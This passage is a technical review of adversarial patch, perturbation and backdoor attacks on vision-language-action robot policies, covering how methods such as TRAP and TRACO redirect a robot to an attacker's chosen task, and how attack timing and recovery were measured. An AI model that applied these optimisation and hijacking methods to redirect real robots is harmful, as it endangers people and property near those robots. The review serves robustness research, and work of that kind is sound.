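CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the policy gives the attacker's value $y$ a high probability, and $I$ is the set of action components under attack. Han and colleagues also drive the policy towards a single target action. Because $y$ is the same for every image, a constant pattern only has to produce the same response each time. The attacker can therefore fit the pattern to recorded images without working out how the robot would get from one image to the next.

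Steering the gripper along a path requires different actions at different moments, for example moving right, then down, then closing. A fixed perturbation is the same at every prediction, so the policy must still respond to changes in the scene to vary its actions. Small errors also add up along the path unless something corrects them. The steering tests by Jin and colleagues moved one wrist joint by a few per cent at best, which is far short of control over a path.

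Completing another task is easier in one respect, since any route to the tomato sauce will do, but every stage has to succeed in the right order. If the robot must reach, grasp, carry and release, and each stage succeeds 90% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 66% of the time. Huang and colleagues saw a similar gap between partial and complete success when they tested a printed patch with a real robot arm. The patch corrupted the policy's plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot picked up the attacker's object in only 5.

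A path that looks right is also no guarantee of a completed task. Huang and colleagues introduced a hijack score that compares the attacked path with the unattacked paths for the two tasks:

$$H = \frac{s_{\mathrm{tgt}} - s_{\mathrm{src}}}{s_{\mathrm{tgt}} + s_{\mathrm{src}}}.$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{tgt}}$ is the similarity of the robot's path to the path for the attacker's task, and $s_{\mathrm{src}}$ is its similarity to the path for the user's task. A score near 1 means the robot moved as if the attacker had given the instruction. When Ye and colleagues compared two patches per task on one policy, the robot completed the attacker's task less often with the patches that had the higher average score (19.2% at 0.125, versus 23.6% at 0.110).

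In November 2025, *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, described existing attacks as producing only undirected failures or motionless robots. It argued that an attacker who wants a long, chosen sequence of actions should tamper with the model's training instead, because training can teach the model actions it couldn't already perform. Work from 2026 has made that description outdated, at least for short pick-and-place tasks, but the argument about missing skills still matters.

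### Borrowing a skill the policy already has

Huang and colleagues' attack, TRAP, targets policies that plan before acting. They first run the unattacked policy with instructions for two objects, the user's and the attacker's, and record its images, plans and actions. The optimiser then places a patch on recorded images, gives the policy the user's instruction, and adjusts the patch until the policy produces the plan and actions recorded for the attacker's object. These targets stay fixed throughout optimisation.

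The plan is a good place to attack because the actions can depend heavily on it. In a test without a patch, Huang and colleagues gave GraspVLA the instruction for one object and the plan for another. The model followed the plan in 94.2% of runs and the instruction in none. In MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the instruction and the plan influenced the actions roughly equally.

The table shows how often, in percent, the robot completed the attacker's task in simulation. Huang and colleagues built each patch from 25 object layouts, and the last row gives results on ten new layouts.

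| What the patch was fitted to | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random noise) | 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Actions only | 9.7 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Plan only | 49.5 | 4.0 | 69.0 |
| Plan and actions | 48.1 | 33.7 | 75.8 |
| Plan and actions, new layouts | 48.0 | 31.6 | 75.2 |

For MolmoAct and GraspVLA, changing only the plan was nearly enough to make the robot complete the attacker's task. With a plan-only patch, InstructVLA wrote out the attacker's subtask, but its actions became repetitive. It completed the task only when the patch also targeted its actions.

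Moving the objects made almost no difference, even though the patch stayed the same, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the Coke can is. We would expect this if the patch changes which object the policy targets and the policy still locates that object itself.

The attacker does need to know what the user will ask for. When Huang and colleagues optimised one patch for several instructions about objects in the scene, it achieved the attacker's goal in 0.7% of runs on MolmoAct, 6% on GraspVLA and 25% on InstructVLA. On the task they chose to test rewording, paraphrased instructions cut the attack's success rate from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, but only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct. An attacker could get around part of this by preparing several patches and choosing one when he hears the instruction, without adjusting it once the run starts.

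### Targets that no longer fit the robot's position

TRAP's target actions come from runs recorded without the patch in the camera image. Suppose that in one of these runs the gripper is directly above the tomato sauce at the twelfth prediction, and the target action is to go down. With the patch, the gripper arrives 3 cm too far to the left. It should now move right before it goes down, but no recorded image shows this position, so the loss doesn't train the patch to produce that movement. The policy may still correct itself, or the patch may interfere with the correction.

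This would explain the scene described earlier, in which three perturbations fitted the recorded actions better than the one Ye and colleagues built from trial runs with their method, TRACO, but failed when the robot moved. The robot strayed further from the target path under those three than under the TRACO perturbation. Ye and colleagues chose the scene as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

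An attack through language shows more clearly what a fixed alteration has to achieve. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* changes a few characters of the written instruction and leaves the images alone. At each prediction, the paper compares the attacked action with what the same policy would do from the same position under the user's normal instruction and under the attacker's. Over most of the run, the attacked policy kept acting as it would under the attacker's instruction, including in positions that its own altered actions had produced. A fixed visual perturbation has to sustain the same behavior without changing the text.

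### Rebuilding the targets from trial runs

TRACO takes its targets from the trial runs described earlier, in which the policy receives the user's instruction $l_{\mathrm{src}}$ and the current perturbation. For each state reached, with clean image $o_i$, the updates bring the policy's attacked answer closer to what it would do there without the perturbation under the attacker's instruction, $l_{\mathrm{tgt}}$:

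$$\ell_i(\delta) = D\left(f(o'_i,\, l_{\mathrm{src}}),\; f(o_i,\, l_{\mathrm{tgt}})\right).$$

$D$ measures the mismatch between predictions, and $o'_i$ is the perturbed image. When the gripper is 3 cm to the left of the sauce, a policy asked for the sauce moves right, so moving right becomes the target. After 30 updates for a faint perturbation, or 100 for a patch, the robot runs again and the software builds new targets from the new states.

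The idea comes from DAgger, an imitation-learning method in which an expert labels the states a learner reaches. DAgger keeps states from earlier rounds, but doing so made this attack less successful. The robot completed the attacker's task in 36.4% of runs on the layouts used for construction when targets came from all rounds, compared with 58.4% when they came only from the latest round. Ye and colleagues suggest that earlier perturbations lead to states the current one no longer reaches, which seems sensible.

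#### Working on the point where the robot gets stuck

Good targets don't help much if the optimiser reduces error at the wrong steps. A more accurate placing movement lowers the average error even when it is useless because the robot never grasped the sauce. Since the same perturbation acts at every prediction, an update that improves the grasp can also make the approach worse.

TRACO therefore measures how far each trial run gets. It takes gripper positions from a successful run of the attacker's task as checkpoints. The attacked run passes a checkpoint if its gripper is within 4 cm at that prediction (8 cm in the second simulator, SimplerEnv). The last checkpoint before the first miss is the frontier. With $\bar\ell_F$ for the average mismatch at the frontiers of the trial runs and $\bar\ell_P$ for the average at the earlier checkpoints, the optimiser minimises

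$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar\ell_F^{\,2} + \bar\ell_P^{\,2}\right), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L} = \bar\ell_F\,\nabla\bar\ell_F + \bar\ell_P\,\nabla\bar\ell_P.$$

The averages are squared so that each group's weight in the gradient on the right equals its current mismatch. If the frontier has a mismatch of 0.3 and the earlier part 0.1, the frontier counts three times as much. If repairing the grasp starts to damage the approach, weight shifts back to the approach.

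In a test on one policy, runs got further from one round to the next in 61.6% of cases and fell back in 7.7%, compared with 27.5% and 21.9% when the states were chosen at random. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoints record where the hand is but not what it holds, so a gripper that closes on air in the right place still passes.

### How much the trial runs added

On LIBERO, Ye and colleagues compared TRACO with an attack that matches actions from recorded runs. They tested five VLAs that differ mainly in how they produce actions. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task, first on the layouts used to construct the attack and then on new ones.

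| Policy | Faint perturbation, recorded targets | Faint perturbation, trial runs | Patch, recorded targets | Patch, trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8 / 45.6 | 89.2 / 79.6 | 56.0 / 54.0 | 69.6 / 67.2 |
| GR00T | 63.2 / 60.0 | 96.4 / 93.6 | 36.0 / 39.6 | 50.8 / 48.0 |
| LangForce | 76.4 / 77.6 | 89.6 / 81.6 | 68.8 / 68.8 | 69.2 / 68.4 |
| FAST | 11.6 / 8.8 | 56.8 / 45.2 | 48.4 / 45.2 | 58.8 / 51.6 |
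| OFT | 28.4 / 24.0 | 94.0 / 79.6 | 23.6 / 23.2 | 19.2 / 18.0 |
| Average | 46.9 / 43.2 | 85.2 / 75.9 | 46.6 / 46.2 | 53.5 / 50.6 |

Random noise never exceeded 0.4%, so hardly any of these redirections happened by accident.

With the faint perturbation, trial runs helped with every policy, by 33 points on average on new layouts. With patches, the average gain was about 4 points, with no gain on LangForce and a loss on OFT. Each figure comes from 250 runs but only five perturbations, one per pair of tasks, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of a few points. The two settings also use different task pairs, so the table doesn't show that trial runs work better with faint perturbations than with patches.

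More computing time can't explain TRACO's gain. For PI with the faint perturbation, the attack with recorded targets took about six and a half hours per task, while TRACO took an hour and a half, including 39 minutes of trial runs. But TRACO also keeps whichever version did best in its trial runs, which an attacker with only recordings can't do.

The ablation on PI separates the ingredients more cleanly:

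| Targets | States for the updates | Faint perturbation | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | 43.6 / 35.2 | 50.4 / 49.6 |
| Rebuilt each round | Random | 58.4 / 54.8 | 64.8 / 62.4 |
| Rebuilt each round | Chosen by progress | 89.2 / 79.6 | 69.6 / 67.2 |

Rebuilding the targets added 13 to 20 points in every column. Choosing states by progress added 25 to 31 points with the faint perturbation but only 5 with patches. Ye and colleagues also took states from both kinds of attacked run and measured how far the actions under each perturbation were from those the policy would take under the attacker's instruction. Rebuilding the targets reduced this error by 30% on average, and lowered it in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout. This supports their explanation of the gain, at least for PI. With patches, PI gained about twice as much as the average policy, so the same ablation might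 show smaller gains on other policies.

#### Adding trial runs to TRAP

TRACO can also supply new targets for TRAP. On InstructVLA in SimplerEnv, this raised completion of the attacker's task from 64.0% to 72.8% on the construction layouts and from 44.0% to 53.6% on new ones. Without trial runs, TRAP lost 20 points on new layouts in this test, whereas Huang and colleagues saw almost no loss. The two studies used different tasks, and this one used five layouts for construction while the original used 25. Perhaps a wider range of recordings provides some of the benefit of trial runs, but nobody has compared the two directly.

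The trial runs didn't make the patches less dependent on wording. When the user paraphrased the instruction, the success rate of TRAP with TRACO fell from 72.8% to 19.6%. The trial runs also did little to help the patches transfer, and their success rate was at most 12% on a variant of InstructVLA that receives joint readings and generates no written plan. Paraphrasing had less effect on the faint perturbations, whose average success rate on LIBERO fell only from 85.2% to 81.2%.

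#### A real arm, and what remains for live feedback

In the physical test, an SO-101 arm had to pick up a toy bee while a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it take a watch instead. It took the watch in 8 of 15 trials with the TRACO patch and in 4 of 15 with the patch from recorded targets. If the two patches were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. When asked to pick up each object, the arm succeeded in 15 of 15 trials for the bee and 14 of 15 for the watch. The result confirms that a fixed printed patch can redirect a real robot, but it is weak evidence that trial runs make a better patch.

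TRACO's perturbation stays fixed during the run, so its gains don't directly measure how much feedback would help an attacker. Its success rates do limit how much feedback could add. On new layouts, GR00T completed the attacker's task in 93.6% of runs under the faint perturbation, so live adjustment could have added at most 6.4 points. With patches, the average was 50.6%, which leaves 49.4 points. Measuring how much of that an attacker could gain would require a live attack on the same tasks, which Ye and colleagues didn't run.

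### Choosing among fixed patches during the run

TRACO relies on a policy that can do the attacker's task when instructed. Ye and colleagues note that the new targets may be useless when the policy can't proceed from where the attack has put it. The policy Yin and colleagues studied had no such skill.

Their diffusion policy for PushT had learned to push the T-shaped block to one place. When they moved the goal in four directions without applying a patch, the policy failed in all 40 runs, and its actions were nearly identical wherever the goal was. They then tried an attack that takes the policy's actions for a moved goal and fits a patch to them. This attack also failed in all 40 trials, as one would expect, because those actions contained almost no information about the new goal.

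Their own attack, TAKO, doesn't use the policy as a teacher. It optimises one patch for each of four directions by maximising the average movement that way:

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\delta) = -\sigma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat a_{k,d_c}(o,\delta)\right].$$

The command $c$ fixes an axis $d_c$ and a sign $\sigma_c$, and $H$ is the number of actions in a chunk. Each patch took about ten minutes to compute. During the run, the operator held down a key to show the corresponding patch, or released all keys to return to clean images.

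#### How reliable the patches were

Yin and colleagues first tested the patches on 300 images per task that the optimiser hadn't used. They counted an image as a success if the patch shifted the predicted movement in the intended direction. A patch with no consistent effect would score about 50%. Averaged over the four directions, the PushT patches scored 98% to 99%, and those for a simulated delivery drone scored 99% or more. For a wheeled robot in a real corridor, the scores ranged from 75% to 97%, depending on how the policy generated its actions. In simulated indoor navigation, they were 66% to 70%.

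These scores don't measure how far the movement shifts. In one PushT test, a small patch in the top left corner shifted the movement in the intended direction on 89% of images, but by only 6 pixels on average in a workspace 512 pixels wide. An operator couldn't steer at all with a patch that scored 79% and shifted the movement by 37 pixels. With one that scored 94% and shifted it by 93 pixels, he could steer but struggled to finish the task. The larger standard patches, which shifted it by 146 pixels, were strong enough for him to steer and finish the task.

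#### What the operator contributed

Four researchers each took the controls for ten trials per task, and they brought the robot or the block to the attacker's target in all 160 trials. The navigation trials best show the value of feedback. The patches pushed the wrong way on about 30% of images, but the operators still succeeded in all 40 trials, presumably because they saw each wrong turn and corrected it.

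Comparing these 160 successes with the failures of the goal-matching patches can't show how much feedback helps, because the two attacks differ both in how the patches were made and in whether someone chose them live.

The PushT drift experiment described earlier does separate them. It had ten paired runs per direction, and the operator's advantage was statistically significant in every direction (p < 0.02). Holding one patch throughout is a weak baseline, though, because nobody would expect it to follow a path with a bend. A stronger baseline would replay the operator's recorded key presses in a new run. PushT is also the only manipulation task of the four, and it takes place on a flat plane with no grasping.

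### When a replayed sequence could be enough

Whether a replayed sequence works depends on what happens to small differences between the new run and the rehearsal. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the gripper's position in the new run and its position in the rehearsal at the same prediction. If each step multiplies this distance by a constant factor $\rho$, then

$$d_t = \rho^{\,t} d_0.$$

Suppose the gripper starts 3 cm from where it started in the rehearsal. A real run also adds small errors, and the last column shows their total if every step adds 1 mm in the same direction.

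| Factor per step | A 3 cm difference after ten steps | Extra distance from 1 mm per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 1.0 | 3.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 1.1 | 7.8 cm | 1.6 cm |

If a grasp must be accurate to 1 cm, the replay works with a factor of 0.8 and fails with the other two.

The factor depends on how the policy behaves under the replayed images. If the images direct it to the tomato sauce, it will head there from either starting point and the difference will shrink. But then one fixed perturbation might be enough, as it is in TRAP and TRACO, so a sequence would be useful mainly for chaining skills, such as fetching the sauce and then opening a drawer. If the patches are so strong that the policy hardly responds to the rest of the scene, it makes the same movements from both starting points and the factor is close to 1. The gripper would then end up 3 cm off, which is close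 enough to sweep the milk off the table but not to pick it up. Pushing a block may well give a factor above 1, because a push slightly off centre turns the block and the next push lands further off.

If the robot misses the grasp, the calculation no longer holds, because the replay continues without the carton. A replay is most likely to succeed when the target is large and the starting position hardly varies, as with a robot that takes each part from the same fixture.

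Searches of arXiv turned up no experiment that replays a precomputed sequence of perturbations against a manipulation policy, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest is a calculation for general control loops in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019). It starts from a model of the loop and works out how a disturbance at time $t$ will affect a chosen part of the state at the final time $T$. The attacker then sets every disturbance to full strength, with the sign that increases the final value:

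$$w[t] = \mathrm{sign}\left(\Phi[T-t]\right).$$

$\Phi[k]$ is the estimated effect of a disturbance $k$ steps later. The whole sequence is fixed before the run begins, and the paper reports that it is a very strong attack. But the attack pushes a quantity as far as possible, which is closer to disrupting the robot than to steering it to a chosen place. It also needs a model of the dynamics, which an attacker would rarely have for a carton sliding between two gripper fingers.

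Older work on game-playing agents also describes attacks as sequences, but these are not replays. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) describes an earlier "enchanting attack", which perturbs successive frames to lead an agent to a state the attacker chose. The paper's own method trains a network that adds perturbations to the incoming frames. A "sequential" attack may therefore respond to every frame, so a reader has to check whether the attacker fixed the list of perturbations before the run.

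## Testing when the attack starts, how long it lasts and what remains

In most experiments so far, the perturbation stays in view throughout the run. Such a run can show that the robot fails, but not which part of the exposure caused the failure.

A timing test can vary the stage of the task at which the perturbation appears and how long it stays. It also has to account for how often the policy reads the camera and for harm that persists after the perturbation is gone. The results affect how much feedback an attacker needs. An attacker doesn't need to observe the robot if showing a patch for two seconds works at almost any moment, but has to watch the robot or predict its timing if the patch works only in the half-second before the grasp.

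### Picking the moment in video games

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the choice of moment with agents that play Atari games. In Pong, altering the image while the ball is far from the paddle costs the agent nothing, but altering it just before the ball arrives can make the agent miss. They measured how much a moment matters by the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

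$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t, a) - \min_a \pi(s_t, a).$$

Here $\pi(s_t, a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s_t$. The attack perturbs the image only when $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold. Across five games, it perturbed a quarter of the images and reduced the agents' reward as much as perturbing every image did.

This attack depends on live feedback for both its timing and its content, since it computes $c$ from the current image and then builds a new perturbation. It shows that most moments in these games matter little, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have picked the important ones beforehand. The same paper introduced the "enchanting attack" mentioned earlier, which led agents to a chosen state in more than 70% of attempts. That attack also uses live feedback, replanning after every step from the state the agent has reached.

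The timing rule doesn't carry over easily to a robot arm. A policy that outputs continuous numbers has no least preferred action. OpenVLA does assign probabilities to action tokens, but the gap could still be misleading. The model might split its probability between two neighbouring tokens that move the arm almost identically, which would make the gap smaller even at a moment when any large error would knock the carton over.

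### How often the policy looks

A perturbation affects a policy only if it appears in an image the policy reads, and policies differ widely in how often they read one. According to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and executes 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot. GR00T N1.5 executes all the actions it predicts. ACT predicts a new chunk of actions at every step and combines the overlapping predictions.

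If a policy reads one image every $K$ steps, and a perturbation appears at a random moment and stays for $d$ steps, then

$$P(\text{the policy reads at least one altered image}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{K}\right).$$

At 20 actions per second, a half-second attack lasts ten steps. A policy that executes 25 actions per prediction has a 40% chance of using an altered image during the attack, but that image would then determine the next 1.25 seconds of movement. A policy that executes eight actions per prediction uses one altered image, or sometimes two. ACT uses all ten, but it combines each resulting prediction with others, some of them from clean images. Studies should therefore report how many predictions were made from altered images, as well as how many seconds the attack lasted.

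Between predictions, the robot can't use the camera to correct errors. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, write the error at the end of a chunk as the sum of the errors in its actions:

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i.$$

This holds for policies that output changes in position. The tests used a backdoor attack, in which tampered training data taught the model to drift whenever a small coloured mark appears in the image. The attack became much more effective when the policy executed four actions per prediction instead of one, and somewhat more effective still with longer chunks. This effect should also apply to optimised patches, because errors add up in the same way whatever caused them. But longer chunks also mean fewer altered predictions in a run, and the diffusion policy described earlier became more robust with them, so they can make an attack either more or less effective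 overall.

Sparse attacks are commonly tested by altering every second or fourth frame, which can give strange results with action chunks. Suppose the policy reads only every eighth frame. An attacker who alters every fourth frame affects either all of the policy's predictions or none, depending on which frame he starts with. If he alters every third frame, he affects a third of them, so this attack may do less damage even though it alters more images.

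### Early and late in a run

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the first half of a run, the second half, and every second, fourth or sixth image. The targets are world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings change and carry an internal estimate of the situation from one image to the next. The timing tests cover four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems such as balancing a pole. The attacker recomputes the perturbation for every attacked image.

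The published averages for these tests include random noise as one of six attacks, which makes the damage look milder. For two of the agents, the table shows random noise separately from the mean of the five optimised attacks. Each score is the average performance over several perturbation sizes, including zero, and the maximum is 100.

| Images attacked | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, optimised | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, optimised |
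|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.2 | 51.5 | 87.2 | 44.0 |
| First half | 93.5 | 71.2 | 90.3 | 63.7 |
| Second half | 93.6 | 78.2 | 92.6 | 76.5 |
| Every second | 92.2 | 74.0 | 91.3 | 69.4 |
| Every fourth | 95.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| Every sixth | 96.2 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 92.8 |

The attacks in three of these rows each alter half of the images, so they differ only in timing. Attacking the first half did the most damage and attacking the second half the least. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' memory, in which an early error can persist after the images are clean again.

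Memory may well contribute, but we would expect some difference between early and late attacks even without it. These tasks award points throughout the run. An attack in the first half can lower the score in both halves, because the agent may need time to recover, while an attack in the second half can't take away points the agent has already earned. A simulated walker that falls over has to get up again whether or not it remembers falling. Resetting the agent's memory halfway through the run, while leaving its body where it is, would show how much of the harm comes through memory.

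*ANNIE* (2025) includes a small test on a manipulation policy. It counts an attack as successful if the arm breaks a safety rule, for example by bringing a knife too close to a person. In the one scenario used to compare schedules, attacking every image always succeeded, and so did an adaptive schedule that altered only about one image in three, attacking often at the start and rarely near the end. Regular attacks on every second or third image succeeded less often. This suggests that early images matter more, but the comparison didn't include the reverse schedule, with most of the attacks near the end. The adaptive schedule also used the current images to decide when to attack, so its advantage may come partly from feedback.

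#### Attacking one stage of the task

"Early" and "late" are crude labels for a manipulation task, whose important stages are the approach, grasp, transport and release. No published experiment seems to have displayed an optimised patch during only one stage at a time and compared the results across stages.

The backdoor in *SilentDrift* comes closest to a test of when the attack starts. By default, its mark appears only once the gripper is within 15 cm of the target object. On LIBERO, this removed 93.2% of one policy's successes and 92.7% of π0's. Showing the mark earlier, or for the whole run, worked about equally well. When the mark first appeared at 5 cm, the attack was much less effective, and Xu, Shang and colleagues suggest that too few steps remained for the drift to build up. So an error that begins in the last 15 cm is often enough to ruin a task. However, the tampered training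 data taught the models to produce that error at that distance. An optimised patch might be unable to cause the error so late, or might work better if shown earlier.

Work on ordinary faults and disturbances also suggests that timing matters. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), which presents a system that detects and corrects errors while people move objects during a run, reports that the robot may lack the space or time to recover if the disturbance comes after the gripper has reached an awkward pose. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) delays the view from an external camera on real robots. The delay sharply reduces success at picking up and placing an object, but its effect depends on the task. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) switches off or freezes a single camera at different points in a run, and researchers could use the same design to test an adversarial patch.

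In a stage-specific test, the software can use the simulator's record of the gripper and carton to detect when a stage begins. It should then show the patch for the same number of predictions in each stage, starting at a random point within the stage. Control runs should show a random patch at the same moments to account for occlusion. Timing the patch by stage helps the researcher measure where the policy is vulnerable, but an attacker would also need to know the stage, or guess it well, to exploit the result.

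### What remains after the patch is removed

Removing a patch gives the policy clean images again, but it doesn't put the gripper back where it would have been without the attack. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) showed the same problem with joint faults instead of patches in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*. They locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, released it, and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the fewer tasks the robot completed.

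Any lasting disturbance may therefore leave a robot worse off. Wu and colleagues asked whether an optimised patch leaves it worse off than other disturbances of similar size do. They used EDPA, the patch attack by Xu and colleagues, mainly against OpenVLA-OFT. Their experiment has four steps.

#### Finding the onset

The patch is in view before it has a clear effect, so Wu and colleagues measure duration from the point where the policy starts to respond. At each boundary between action chunks, they measure the action deviation:

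$$d_t = m\left(f(x'_t, l) - f(x_t, l)\right), \qquad m(v) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |v_i|.$$

The function $m$ averages the absolute differences over the $D$ components of the action. They take the same measurement with a random patch and use its 95th percentile as a threshold, $\tau$. The onset is the first boundary at which the optimised patch exceeds the threshold twice in a row:

$$t^* = \min\{t : d_t > \tau \ \text{and}\ d_{t+1} > \tau\}.$$

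The threshold is set so that the random patch exceeds it at about one boundary in 20. A run on the Long suite can have 65 boundaries, so the random patch would cross the threshold about three times in a run that long. Requiring two crossings in a row removes most of these false alarms.

The rule detects the start of a sustained response, but some harm occurs earlier. On LIBERO-Long, the median onset is at step 58, almost three seconds into the run. If the patch disappears at the onset boundary, only 77.9% of the runs succeed, compared with 94.8% when the robot has seen a random patch instead. According to the formulas, the saved state comes before the robot executes that boundary's actions, so smaller or isolated errors before the onset must have caused some of the damage.

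#### Restoring the state and removing the patch

Wu and colleagues save the simulator state when the attack starts and again one, two and five chunks later. They do this for the run with the optimised patch, a run without a patch, and each control. They then load each saved state, remove the disturbance, and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps left. A run counts as recovered if the robot completes the task before the steps run out.

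LIBERO's standard snapshot leaves out the gripper's internal controller command, the camera and joint readings from when the state was saved, and some variables that set the position and appearance of fixtures. As a result, a run resumed from the snapshot can differ from the original even if nothing else has changed. In one case, pixel values differed by up to 198 out of 255 although the stored physics was identical. Wu and colleagues added the missing parts and checked that a resumed run reproduced the original actions, length and outcome.

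This check matters because a faulty restoration can cause failures that look like lasting effects of the patch. Undisturbed runs served as a second check, and all of them recovered after restoration.

#### Controls that add errors to the actions

A random patch controls for occlusion, but it usually causes smaller action errors than an optimised patch. Lower recovery after the optimised patch might therefore just reflect larger errors. To test this, Wu and colleagues record $\rho_t$, the size of the action error that the optimised patch causes at each boundary. In two further conditions, the policy sees clean images and the software adds an error of size $\rho_t$ directly to its actions.

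For the deviation-matched control, the software draws a new random direction $u_t$ at every boundary. For the fixed-direction control, it draws one direction $u$ per episode and keeps it:

$$\eta^{\mathrm{dev}}_t = \rho_t\,\frac{u_t}{m(u_t)}, \qquad \eta^{\mathrm{fix}}_t = \rho_t\,\frac{u}{m(u)}.$$

Dividing by $m$ gives each error an average size of $\rho_t$. The deviation-matched errors partly cancel over time, while the fixed-direction errors always point the same way, like the constant error in the one-dimensional example.

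The optimised patch also makes the policy output its normal action plus an error. The controls change the direction of that error and whether it depends on the scene.

#### Recovery rates

The table shows the percentage of runs that recovered, grouped by the number of chunks between the start of the attack and its removal. Five chunks last two seconds.

| Suite | Chunks after onset | Optimised patch | Fixed-direction errors | Deviation-matched errors | Random patch | Episodes |
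|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 77 |
| Long | 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 75 |
| Long | 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 74 |
| Long | 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 69 |
| Goal | 0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 93 |
| Goal | 1 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 92 |
| Goal | 2 | 75.0 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 92 |
| Goal | 5 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89 |

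After five chunks, the adversarial excess over the fixed-direction control is 50.7 percentage points on Long (95% interval 37.7 to 62.3) and 46.1 points on Goal. The excess is positive for all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, and zero for the other Goal task, so a few unusual tasks can't explain it.

In this experiment, showing a fixed patch until two seconds after the onset would have been enough to make most runs fail. Removing the patch still helps the robot. When it stays in view for the whole run, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 9% of runs on Long and 20% on Goal, although those figures cover all 100 episodes per suite.

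Base OpenVLA did worse. At the onset, 29.4% of its runs recovered after the optimised patch and 55.9% after the random one. Five chunks later, the figures were 3.0% and 42.4%, a difference of 39.4 points (95% interval 24.2 to 57.6). These results come from only 34 episodes at the onset and 33 five chunks later. They show that the lasting effect isn't just occlusion, but Wu and colleagues report no action-error controls for this policy, so the effect could still come from larger action errors.

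### What the action-error controls leave open

The optimised patch causes action errors in a fairly consistent direction. Wu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the errors at consecutive boundaries, which is 1 when two errors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.813 on Long and 0.699 on Goal, compared with 0.370 and 0.241 for the random patch. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-direction errors are even more consistent and most runs with them recovered.

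However, a random constant direction is a weak control, because the patch may push in an unusually harmful one. Pushing the gripper up by a centimetre during the approach may be harmless, while pushing it down by the same amount may jam it into the table. A stronger control would try perhaps 20 constant directions on separate episodes and use the most harmful. If that did as much damage as the patch, the errors wouldn't need to depend on the scene to be that harmful.

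The patch and a random control can also have the same average error but move the robot differently. Suppose the average error over seven action components is 0.1, for a total of 0.7. The patch could put nearly all of that into downward movement, while a control matched on average error would spread it over position, rotation and the gripper. The downward error would then be several times larger under the patch. Randomly flipping the signs of the patch's recorded errors would avoid this, because each component would keep its size.

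The patch therefore does more lasting harm than random errors of the same average size. Wu and colleagues say their experiments don't identify the mechanism.

#### Out of time or beyond repair

No object left the workspace in any run, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps. Wu and colleagues infer that the patch mostly made the task harder to finish in the remaining time, without doing irreversible damage.

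The second observation is weak evidence for this, because failed episodes in LIBERO normally end by running out of steps. An episode would also end that way if a carton were lying on its side within the workspace and the policy could never pick it up. On Long, the robot spent more steps touching the scene after the optimised patch (8.9 on average, against 3.9 after the random patch and 0.5 without a patch), so it may have moved some objects. On Goal, contact was negligible in every condition, so physical damage is unlikely there.

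Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main problem either. If the study uses the usual limits of 520 steps for Long and 300 for Goal, a typical run had about 21 seconds left on Long and over 12 on Goal when the patch disappeared after five chunks. More likely, the arm had reached positions from which the policy makes little progress, however long it runs. Doubling the remaining steps would help to settle this, because runs that were only late would then succeed.

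#### Which episodes the comparison includes

An episode counts at a boundary only if every condition has a valid state there. On Long, this reduces the number of episodes from 77 at the onset to 69 after five chunks. If the eight dropped episodes were unusual, their absence could distort the trend.

The missing episodes can't account for the gap between recovery rates after the optimised patch and after fixed-direction errors. After the patch, the policy recovered in 25 of 69 episodes, or 36.2%. If all eight missing episodes had also recovered, the rate would be 33 in 77, or 43%. If none had, it would be 32%. Even in the worst case, with the missing episodes all recovering after the patch and all failing after fixed-direction errors, the gap would still be 35 percentage points.

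The other exclusions are harder to assess. Each suite had 100 episodes, so 23 are missing on Long even at the onset. The comparison probably leaves out episodes that the policy can't solve, because the undisturbed runs recovered in 100% of the included episodes, while OpenVLA-OFT normally completes only 91% of Long runs. The recovery rates therefore describe only a selected group of the tasks the robot might attempt.

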